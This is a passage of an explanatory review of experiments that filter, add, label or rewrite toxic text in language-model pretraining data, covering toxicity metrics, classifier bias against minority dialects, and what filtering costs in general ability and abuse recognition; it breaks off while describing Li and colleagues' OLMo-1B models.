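# How hostile text in pretraining data affects language models: experiments that filter, add or label it

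## What do these experiments vary, and what do they measure?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, most of it from web pages. Some of that text is hostile, such as insults, slurs, threats and vicious forum arguments. Since about 2021, several research groups have trained models from scratch on collections of writing that differ mainly in how much hostile text they contain or whether it is labeled, and have then scored what the models write.

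Training on the big collection goes by the name of pretraining, and it is the first and largest stage. The text arrives as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training nudges up the probability of the token that really came next. Over a whole document x, the quantity to maximise is

log π(x) = Σⱼ log π(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

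where xⱼ is the j-th token and π is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. The result is a base model. Few people ever use one directly. Developers first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, and a chatbot has been through several rounds of this. The rounds together make up post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions and turn down dangerous requests.

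The pretraining loss does not distinguish decent text from hostile text. If one in ten replies to a certain kind of forum post is an insult, pretraining trains the model to give insults a tenth of the probability at that point. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as imitation of internet text, including its falsehoods and offensive comments. Post-training can make such replies rarer, but it is an open question whether developers should also change the pretraining data, and how.

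### Removing, adding and labelling

Some experiments remove toxic text from the pretraining data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to strike readers as abusive, and deleted every document above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used higher thresholds, between 0.95 and 0.3, and also tried deleting the documents with the lowest scores instead.

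Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They kept a set of C4 text fixed and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%.

Korbak's team used conditional training, which keeps the toxic text but labels it. A classifier scored every sentence, and the team put one of two control tokens, meaning roughly "good" and "bad", in front of each. The model still trains on the toxic text, but learns to associate it with the "bad" token. To get clean text from the trained model, one starts the prompt with the "good" token.

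Each manipulation needs a comparison model with the same architecture and the same amount of training, so that only the toxic text differs. Korbak and colleagues come close to that ideal. All their models use the design of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million adjustable parameters, and train on 3.32 billion tokens. The filtered version reaches that total by repeating the documents that remain. Welbl and colleagues trained all their 1.4-billion-parameter models for 300,000 steps, and saw no sign that those trained on the smaller sets were overfitting (memorising repeated text at the expense of everything else). Longpre's team also kept the number of steps fixed, but concede that a loss in question answering after filtering may come from having less data to learn from.

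Filters also remove text that isn't abusive. In the collections that Longpre and colleagues examined, documents with high toxicity scores were longer and scored higher on text quality. Books scored especially high on both toxicity and quality, since they combine well-edited prose with strong language and erotic scenes. So a model given filtered text was probably trained on fewer novels as well as fewer insults, and its scores reflect both changes.

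Experiments that put toxic text into pretraining data either replace some of the clean text or add to it. Suppose the clean model trains on 20 billion tokens and the second model's data should be 10% toxic. In a replacement design, the second model trains on 18 billion clean tokens and 2 billion toxic ones. Both models train on the same amount of text, but if the second does worse on general knowledge, nobody can tell whether the toxic text or the loss of clean text caused it. In an addition design, the second model trains on all 20 billion clean tokens plus about 2.2 billion toxic ones. It loses no clean text, but it trains on 11% more text, and for a small model more text of nearly any kind may help. Filtering with a fixed token budget is the reverse of replacement, since repeats of clean documents take the place of toxic ones.

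Li and colleagues say they chose addition because it rules out harm from lost clean data. Their training sets range from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so any improvement with more 4chan text could be partly due to the extra training. 4chan is also the only source of added text, and its posts differ from C4 pages in subject, length and tone as well as hostility, so a higher dose changes all of these at once. Adding the same quantity of harmless forum chat to a control model's training data would help to separate the effect of hostility from the others. Labelling avoids most of these problems because the labelled and unlabelled models are trained on the same documents.

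### Scoring a text for toxicity

Nearly all of these studies use a classifier both to sort the training text and to score what the model writes. The most common is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built for online comments. It defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its score is a calibrated probability that people would find a text toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be seen as toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severe. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. Korbak's team used Detoxify, a freely available classifier that was also trained on comments.

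Automatic toxicity scores don't always match human judgment. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%. Classifiers of this kind tend to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority ("I'm a gay man"). Scores are also hard to compare between studies, because teams use different classifiers, prompts and sampling.

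### The dose and its units

The dose is the share of pretraining text that is toxic, and its size depends heavily on what researchers count. Gehman's team counted documents and called a document toxic if its Perspective score was 0.5 or more. Korbak's team scored sentences because its classifier, Detoxify, was trained on short texts. Li's team counted tokens by source, treating 4chan as almost wholly toxic and C4 as almost wholly clean. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports the number of matches per million tokens against a list of harmful phrases.

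These units do not convert neatly into one another. Longpre's team found that high-toxicity documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average document. At that length, if 2% of documents are toxic, they contain about 5% of the tokens, although many of their sentences may be harmless. A percentage of tokens can also be ambiguous. Adding a 25% dose of toxic text to 20.1 billion clean tokens gives a total of 26.8 billion if the 25% is a share of the mixture, and 25.1 billion if it is a share of the clean text. Li's team reports 25.7 billion, which matches neither exactly.

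The version of the corpus also affects how much text a filter removes. Welbl's team found that 0.6% of C4 documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Longpre's team used the same classifier and cut-off on their version of C4 and removed 24%. Part of the reason is that the original C4 excluded every page containing a word from a list of obscenities, and Longpre's team rebuilt it without that step. The gap is forty-fold, so there are probably other causes too, such as how each team scored long pages.

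Toxic text makes up a few per cent of unaltered web data at most. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. In OpenAI's own collection for GPT-2 the share was 4.3%, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. Among 100,000 sentences from the books used to train GPT-1, it was 9.1%. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label three million pages and found toxic shares of 4.1% in Common Crawl (the raw web archive behind most such collections), 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.1% in C4. Their definition is wider and includes pornography, misinformation, guides to crime and the promotion of self-harm. Hate and violence alone came to 0.2–0.3%. The highest share in Li's experiment, 25%, is far above this range, and Li's team themselves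 call it exaggerated.

### Scoring what a model writes

One way to test a model is to enter only the marker that opens a new document and let the model write. Korbak's team drew 4,096 such samples from each model, each 10 to 128 tokens long, and averaged their Detoxify scores. The average for the model with ordinary pretraining was 0.0141. It is this low because most of what a model writes is harmless, and rare bad samples have little effect on the average.

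Gehman's team instead measured how toxic a model's worst sample was likely to be. In 2020 they drew 10,000 unprompted passages from each of five models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL in two settings, one for web text and one for Wikipedia. They then estimated the expected highest toxicity score among n passages. It passed 0.5 within 100 passages for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 for most. The finding that a model could produce abusive text unprompted was new at the time, but these were base models without the safety training that chatbots now get, so the result doesn't describe current chatbots.

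To test models the way people mostly use them, with a prompt, the same team built RealToxicityPrompts, the test most later studies use. They split OpenWebText into sentences, scored each with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, for example), because toxic sentences would be scarce in a random sample. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

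Two numbers come out. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5. Here is a miniature version with invented scores, three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
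| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, 0.11 | 0.30 | no |
| C | 0.91, 0.55, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.91 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.61. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. The average of all twelve scores is 0.31.

Both numbers depend on a model's most toxic continuations, so both rise when it generates more continuations per prompt. GPT-2's toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. A much lower rate of toxic continuations can produce the 0.48. If each continuation had an independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, this probability would be 1 − 0.974²⁵ = 0.48. The true average rate must be somewhat higher than 2.6%, because the risk is concentrated in certain prompts. Some of those look innocent but end with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

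A model can also score well without a prompt but poorly with one. CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was by far the least toxic of the five models without a prompt, but its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.44, only slightly better than GPT-2's.

Welbl's team point out that twenty tokens are often too few to judge a remark, and that cutting the text off mid-word can leave a fragment that happens to be a swear word. Later users don't all run the test the same way. Li's team, for instance, sample 3,000 of the prompts and report toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

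RealToxicityPrompts is also weighted towards crude language, because Perspective relies a good deal on swear words and slurs. For hostility without them, researchers use *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, written by GPT-3. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind for each group, then prompted GPT-3 with a few of them to write similar ones. They produced about 14,000 of the statements with a classifier in the loop, steering GPT-3 towards toxic sentences that the classifier would rate as harmless and harmless ones that it would flag as toxic. In the finished set, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slur, and human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech.

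Li's team use ToxiGen statements as prompts and score the continuations with Perspective. ToxiGen's examples include veiled insults that Perspective rates as neutral, so a model that answers one veiled insult with another could get a low toxicity score.

### Recognising toxicity

Longpre's team measure a model's ability to recognise abuse separately from its tendency to write it, because a platform that wants a model for moderating comments cares about recognition. They fine-tune each pretrained model on texts that people have labelled for hate or offence, from ToxiGen and two other datasets, and test it on texts it has not seen. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the percentage chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Their model trained on the unfiltered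 Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, code and papers, scores 90.8 on ToxiGen. They do no fine-tuning before the toxic-writing tests, so the two measurements describe the model at different stages.

Li's team also look inside the base model for signs that it distinguishes toxic text from benign text. They feed it 8,960 ToxiGen texts and record the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) at each attention head, a small component that combines information from earlier tokens. For each head, they train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell toxic texts from benign ones using only that head's activations. They train the probes on four fifths of the texts and test them on the rest. If a head's probe does well, the head's activations contain information about toxicity that a classifier can use, whether or not the model uses it when generating text.

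## What happens when toxic documents are filtered out?

Models write less toxic text if developers delete toxic documents before pretraining. Three research groups tested this between 2021 and 2023, and all three confirmed it. But the toxicity of the models' output fell by much less than the toxic share of the data did, and models trained on filtered data did worse on several other tests.

### How a filter works

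A developer first scores every document with a toxicity classifier. One such classifier, Perspective, is meant for comments, and a web page can be a hundred times as long as a comment. An article with one vicious paragraph may therefore score high or low, depending on how the developer splits it and combines the scores of the pieces.

Next the developer picks a threshold. Perspective's documentation suggests anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Since the score is a probability, a threshold of 0.2 deletes some pages that the classifier estimates are nearly 80% likely to seem harmless to readers. Welbl and colleagues set their thresholds at 0.2 and below, and acknowledge that 0.7 to 0.9 would be more advisable for moderating comments.

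The developer then deletes every document above the threshold, including any harmless parts, and must decide how to replace the missing tokens. Researchers usually repeat the surviving documents in experiments, as Korbak and colleagues did. If only 22% of documents remain, as at Welbl's strictest threshold, each one appears roughly 4.5 times as often as in the unfiltered run. Adding new text avoids the repetition, but that text also needs filtering and changes the mix of subjects.

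No classifier catches everything, so some toxic text always remains. Take a corpus of one million documents, 1% of them toxic, and a filter that catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly deletes 1% of the clean ones:

| | Toxic | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deleted | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Left | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |

After filtering, 1,000 of the remaining 981,100 documents are toxic, or 0.10%, about a tenth of the original share. More than half of the deleted documents were clean, even though the filter deleted only one clean document in a hundred, because clean documents are much more common than toxic ones. Repeating the remaining documents leaves the toxic share at 0.10%, since toxic and clean documents repeat at the same rate. Adding 18,900 unfiltered documents instead would raise it to 0.12%.

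In general, if d is the original dose, c the share of toxic documents that the filter catches and w the share of clean documents that it wrongly deletes, the remaining dose is

d′ = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − w)]

When toxic text is rare and w is small, the denominator is close to 1, so d′ is roughly d(1 − c). The drop in dose then depends almost entirely on the catch rate, while w determines how much good text the developer loses. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and w.

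A filter may catch less than 90% of toxic documents. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) had people check what their filter caught and what it missed. The filter uses a language model instead of a toxicity classifier. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an unfiltered 366-gigabyte corpus of C4 and their own web scrapes. They then appended a "trigger phrase", such as "Antifa is anti-American.", to the opening of each document and computed log p(t | d), the log-probability the model gave the phrase t after the opening d. A high value suggests that the document expresses similar views. They scored each document against four phrases and deleted it if any score was above −4.0. This removed 3.7% of the text, on top of what a list of banned words had already removed.

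Ngo and colleagues had eleven coworkers read samples of the documents that the filter flagged and the documents it kept. The readers judged 9.43% of the flagged documents harmful, against 0.66% of the kept ones. If those rates hold for the 3.7% that the final threshold removed, the filter caught only about 35% of the harmful documents, reducing their share from about 1.0% to 0.66%. Ngo and colleagues also describe the flagged group as the top tenth of documents by likelihood, which would mean the filter caught about 61%. The word list had already removed the easy cases, which would make any second filter look less effective.

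The readers judged 83% of the flagged documents harmless, and another 6% were neutral accounts of a sensitive topic or arguments against hateful views. The deleted pages included a newspaper's house rules for reader comments and a news article about German car exports.

### How far toxicity falls

The most detailed measurements come from Longpre and colleagues, who trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare many choices about pretraining data. For toxicity they used five Perspective thresholds, the word list that the makers of C4 originally applied, and an "inverse" filter that deletes the least toxic documents. These are the results on C4:

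| Filter | Data kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic replies to identity prompts | Toxicity recognition | Question answering, against no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (deletes scores below 0.06) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 90.1 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 88.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | 88.3 | +0.2% |
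| 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | 88.1 | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | 87.5 | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 87.3 | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 84.3 | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% | 87.3 | not reported |

The identity prompts come from templates that name a gender, race or religion. The model writes 50 continuations of each prompt, and the column gives the average share that score at least 0.5 on Perspective. Toxicity recognition is the average area under the ROC curve on four test sets.

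The lightest filter had no measurable effect on toxicity. At thresholds below 0.9, all three toxicity measures fell steadily, and at 0.3 the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was less than half what it was without filtering. Filtering with a word list reduced toxicity about as much as using a classifier with a threshold between 0.7 and 0.5. This may partly reflect how toxicity was measured, since Perspective relies heavily on swear words and a word list removes exactly those.

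The same thresholds reduced toxicity less on the Pile. The strictest one kept 60% of the data and cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44.4% to 31.4%, a much smaller drop than on C4. On toxic prompts, stricter filtering did not always lower the probability, which was 80.4% at a threshold of 0.9 but 83.3% at 0.7 and 0.5. Filtering with the word list resulted in a lower probability on these prompts (76.1%) than the strictest classifier filter (78.5%), while deleting less text.

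Welbl's team used much lower thresholds on a version of C4 already filtered with the word list. LAMBADA, in the last column, tests whether a model can predict the final word of a passage, which requires using the whole passage.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 50.1% |
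| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 34.9% |

Even a model that trained only on the cleanest fifth of C4 produced a toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts, given 25 tries at each. (The team behind *Safety Pretraining* later went to a similar extreme, with a model that trained only on the text they rated safest.)

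Ngo's team also measured a drop. Among their models of 355 million parameters, maximum toxicity was 0.93 with unfiltered data, 0.88 with the word list alone and 0.78 with the word list and all four trigger phrases. Small differences between these numbers probably mean little, since a filter with just one of the phrases ("Social justice warriors hate the white race.") gave 0.75, although it must have deleted less text than the four together.

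#### Does toxicity fall in proportion to the dose?

Longpre et al. found that filtering out toxic documents reduced a model's toxicity but didn't eliminate it. Their filter at a threshold of 0.5 removed every document that counts as toxic under the usual cut-off, which was 24% of their C4 data. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only fell from 41.8% to 30.0%.

The metric understates the drop because it counts one toxic continuation in 25 the same as several. If the continuations were independent, 41.8% would correspond to a 2.1% chance for each one and 30.0% to 1.4%, a fall of a third. The identity prompts give an average rate directly, which fell by just over half, from 3.9% to 1.8%. Filtering did not bring either rate close to zero.

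Much of the toxicity that remains after filtering probably comes from documents below the threshold. A page that scores 0.3 can still contain an insult, and there are many such pages. Welbl's results support this, because toxicity kept falling as the threshold went from 0.2 to 0.05, even though every filter removed all documents scoring 0.5 or more. Abusive prompts are another source, since a model that has learned to stay on topic and match the style of the preceding text is likely to continue them abusively. Some of the measured toxicity also isn't real, since Perspective flags harmless text too.

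Comparisons between corpora also suggest a weak link between toxic training data and toxic output. Welbl's team compared their unfiltered C4 model with GPT-2, whose training data had about seven times the share of toxic documents. Without a prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.33 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for the C4 model. With non-toxic prompts it was 0.48 and 0.44, and with toxic prompts there was almost no difference. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

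Welbl's and Longpre's unfiltered models score almost the same on both kinds of prompt, even though the measured percentage of toxic documents in their versions of C4 differs forty-fold. If both measurements were right, that percentage would hardly matter. More likely, the two studies measured different things, and the percentage of "toxic documents" in a corpus is a poor guide to what a model will write unless the same people scored everything in the same way.

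#### What human readers make of it

All of these figures are partly circular. Longpre's and Welbl's teams used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the models, so a model could do well by avoiding text that Perspective rates as toxic, whether or not it is.

Welbl's team therefore also had people rate the toxicity of 300 continuations for each model or method, deliberately including many with high Perspective scores. Each continuation got at least three ratings from a pool of 49 annotators. The average human rating fell as the interventions got stronger, in largely the same order as the Perspective scores, so filtering does reduce what people consider toxic. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the average human score dropped from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. The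 standard errors range from 0.02 to 0.04, so the first drop is fairly clear and the second less so.

High Perspective scores became much less reliable after strong filtering, though. People judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One would expect this from any imperfect classifier. Suppose it flags every toxic text and one harmless text in 200. If a model writes 50 toxic texts in a thousand, about 5 of the 55 flags are false alarms. If a cleaner model writes only 5, there are still about 5 false alarms, but they make up half of the flags.

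The false alarms are concentrated in text about particular groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and found about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. So below some level, a lower Perspective score may mean only that the model mentions gay people less often.

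Filtering a model's output takes less compute than retraining it on filtered data. Welbl's team generated up to four continuations of each prompt with the unfiltered model and kept the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the least toxic if none passed. The probability of toxicity fell to 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.17 for the strictest training filter alone. Combining the two methods lowered it to 0.08 and 0.01, so the training filter still helped.

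### What filtering costs

#### General ability

Welbl's models got worse at predicting ordinary text as the filter got stricter. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had about the same loss on C4 as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy on LAMBADA was lower than the smaller model's (34.9% against 41.9%). Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token, so lower is better. Human readers rated the filtered model's output about as comprehensible, grammatical and relevant to the prompt as without filtering.

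Filtering mostly hurt the model's ability to predict toxic text. On web pages with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52. The filtered model therefore gave each token on those pages, on geometric average, about 41% of the probability that the unfiltered model did (e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.41). On the least toxic pages, loss rose by 0.17, which corresponds to 84%. Some of the rise on toxic pages is intended. The rise on the least toxic pages is an unwanted side effect, though an unsurprising one given that the filter removed 78% of the documents.

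In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, models also got worse at answering questions as the filter got stricter. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a set of questions and answers, then tested it on about 30 sets from different fields. At a threshold of 0.3, scores fell by 4.4% on questions from the web and 3.8% on Wikipedia questions, but only 0.3% on academic questions.

Which documents a filter removes matters, probably more than how many. In the same experiments, the inverse filter deleted 8% of C4, and question answering improved by 1.7%. A filter for text quality, which keeps pages resembling Wikipedia and books, deleted more than half of the corpus, and scores still rose by 0.7%. These results cast doubt on the explanation that the toxicity-filtered models did worse because they had less data. A toxicity filter removes well-written text, such as books, along with the abuse.

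Ngo's team tested whether the filtered model scored lower because the benchmarks contain toxic text. In the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard test set of news text, 2.3% of the examples contain words from the team's list of banned words, some in plainly hateful sentences. A model trained without such text would be at a disadvantage on those examples. The team removed them from the tests and compared two smaller models, but the gap barely changed. On LAMBADA, the unfiltered model scored 48.97% and the filtered model 46.15% before the removal, compared with 48.89% and 46.17% after it. Toxic test examples therefore don't explain the filtered model's lower scores, at least for these two models.

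In the larger models trained by Ngo and colleagues, the crudest filter, a word list, did the most harm when used alone, cutting LAMBADA accuracy from 68.0% to 62.2%. Adding the likelihood filter, which deleted a further 3.7% of the text, brought accuracy back up to 67.5%. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the additional filter left a better corpus. That may be right, but it is odd that such a small cut undid nearly all the damage, and they report only one figure for each setting. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

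#### Recognising abuse

A model that has seen little abuse is also worse at recognizing it. Compared with no filter, Longpre's recognition scores fell by about 1.5 points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 4.5 points at 0.3. The loss at 0.3 came mostly from DynaHate, a collection of hateful statements that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen changed by less than a point.

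The smaller differences need some caution because Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model. On one of the four tests, the two scores differ by 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1), as much as the strictest filter changed the score on that test. But the trend looks real, because the averages of the two sets over all four tests agree to within about 0.1, and the decline appears at every step on C4 and again on the Pile.

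Welbl's team, using a different method, also found that filtering made a model worse at recognizing toxic text. They trained a toxicity classifier on the model's internal representations, and its F1 score (which combines how many toxic texts it catches with how many of the texts it flags are toxic) dropped from 0.78 to 0.73 after the strictest filter. This matters for any method that depends on a model detecting abuse in its own output.

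The inverse filter, which deleted the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, produced the best toxicity recognition on all four tests. It also made the model's writing more toxic, raising toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 41.8% to 49.6%. Longpre's team conclude that developers should favour recognition during pretraining and deal with toxic output later, by fine-tuning or by steering the model as it writes. That advice depends on the later methods working well, which the team did not test on these models.

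#### Text by and about minorities

A filter inherits its classifier's bias against minority dialects and mentions of minorities. Comments that mention gay people or Muslims are more often abusive than other comments, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of these groups as a sign of abuse. Welbl's team found that Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African American English, against 15.4% in the dialect closer to white American usage. Filtering with such a classifier removes harmless text by or about these groups at a higher rate, and some of that text is already scarce, with only 0.07% of C4 documents in African American English.

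Filtering raised the models' loss more on text associated with some groups than others. Before filtering, loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was nearly identical (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group tested and suffered the largest increase. Tweets in African American English already had a much higher loss than the other tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

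Welbl and colleagues warn that small loss gaps don't prove that a model treats groups equally. They show it for the case of filtering a model's output. If the filter accepts every possible text with probability at least ε, it can multiply the probability of any particular document by no less than ε. The log-probability of the document then falls by at most −ln ε, and spread over n tokens the loss rises by at most

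−(1/n) ln ε

For a 100-token document and a filter that rejects 99% of text about women, the formula gives a loss increase of at most 0.046 per token. The model would produce almost no text about women, yet its average loss would barely change. Welbl's team expect similar problems with filters on training data, although the formula covers only filters on output.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same kind of harm in methods applied to a finished model. They tested fine-tuning on non-toxic text, two ways of steering the model's choice of words, and a filter on its output. These methods reduced writing quality more for prompts that were in African American English or mentioned minorities than for other prompts, according to both automatic measures and human readers. Xu's team attribute this to spurious correlations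 in the toxicity datasets the methods rely on. None of the methods deletes pretraining text, so the direct evidence about filtering is still Welbl's. But the shared cause makes Welbl's evidence more believable, and it suggests that a better classifier would help in both cases.

Researchers who have studied C4 disagree about filtering. According to Longpre's team, one group advised against it because so little text from American minorities, or from countries like India and Nigeria, remained afterward. Another group found a significant amount of hate speech and pornography left over and asked for more filtering. Both findings can be true, because a filter can delete harmless text about gay people and still miss politely worded racism.

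### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Filtering out a toxic document also removes everything else in it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep that content by having a language model rewrite the toxic passages without changing their meaning.

They start by fine-tuning a small model on hate speech, so that it assigns high probability to hateful words. A second, ordinary model then gets the toxic text with an instruction to rewrite it politely. At each token the method compares the two models' probabilities. Where they differ a lot, it lowers the scores of the tokens that the hateful model favours most strongly. The strength of the correction is

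α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

where δ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If they agree, δ is 0, α is 0, and the rewriting model proceeds almost undisturbed. At δ = 1, α is about 0.41. The same α also sets how many tokens the method suppresses, within fixed limits, so most of the vocabulary stays available when there is little risk.

The method generates several versions of each rewrite at different levels of randomness. It scores each version as λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s, where t is its toxicity as measured by Detoxify, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two. The highest-scoring version replaces the original.

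Shao's team rewrote a collection of hate speech this way and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. On ToxiGen prompts, the model's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. They report that their method also gave the best results of those they compared on three larger models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

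These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the paper suggests. Shao and colleagues present rewriting as a way to stop models from learning toxicity in the first place, but all four models had already finished pretraining on ordinary data. The experiment shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning on politely rewritten hate speech makes an existing model less toxic. The researchers also used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the final models, so some of the gain could come from avoiding whatever Detoxify flags. They compare rewriting with other detoxification methods but not with deleting the same passages, which is the comparison a developer would need.

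Rewriting might save some of the text that filters wrongly delete, if the classifier's mistakes led only to light edits. It could also turn dialect into standard English, and a model trained without hostile examples would presumably be as poor at recognising abuse as one trained on strictly filtered text. Shao's team did not test these possibilities. *Safety Pretraining* did train models from scratch on text that included rephrased versions of harmful web pages.

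### What developers filter

Longpre's team surveyed the training data of 17 well-known models, from BERT in 2018 to LLaMA. The data for all 17 went through some kind of quality filter, but only four models had their data filtered for toxicity: T5's with the C4 word list, Chinchilla's with Google's SafeSearch, BLOOM's with a pornography filter, and LaMDA's with classifiers that screened dialogue. According to the survey, many of the most prominent developers don't document their procedures, and those that do rarely explain their choices.

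Other choices about training data can change how toxic a model is, even if the developer never runs a toxicity filter. In Longpre's experiments on C4, every strength of quality filter made the models write more toxic text, by 7% to 11% on the team's combined measure. Deleting the pages with the highest quality scores also made them more toxic, by about 10%, and the team has no good explanation for that. Removing Wikipedia from the Pile raised toxic writing by about 4%, presumably because it is among the most civil text in the collection, and removing books lowered toxic writing by about 6%.

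Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 23.8 trillion tokens of "diverse, curated, high-quality" pretraining text, with separate curation for web pages, code and scientific documents. It also reports that the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those rates come after extensive post-training, including safety training, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of pretraining text.

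## What happens when toxic text is added in measured amounts?

Adding toxic text to pretraining data makes the base model write more toxic text, as the filtering experiments suggest. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues also found that models trained on some 4chan text were easier to detoxify. After the same post-training, these models wrote less toxic text than the model trained only on clean text. Later papers cite this result as a reason not to filter.

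In 2020 Gehman and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents to detoxify it, then ran the same procedure on toxic documents to see how strongly such training could control a model. They used a single amount of toxic text on an already trained model, while Li's team trained models from scratch with six different amounts.

Two earlier findings suggested that adding toxic text might help. Longpre and colleagues had shown that filtering it out makes a model worse at recognising abuse. Andrew Lee and others had found in 2024 that post-training leaves in place the parts of a model that produce toxic text and only teaches the model to bypass them. The reasoning was that if developers can't erase a model's knowledge of toxicity, they could strengthen it in pretraining to give post-training a clearer target.

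### The models

All the models use the design of OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. The researchers trained two models with different random seeds on each of the six mixtures, which ranged from 0% to 25% 4chan text. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

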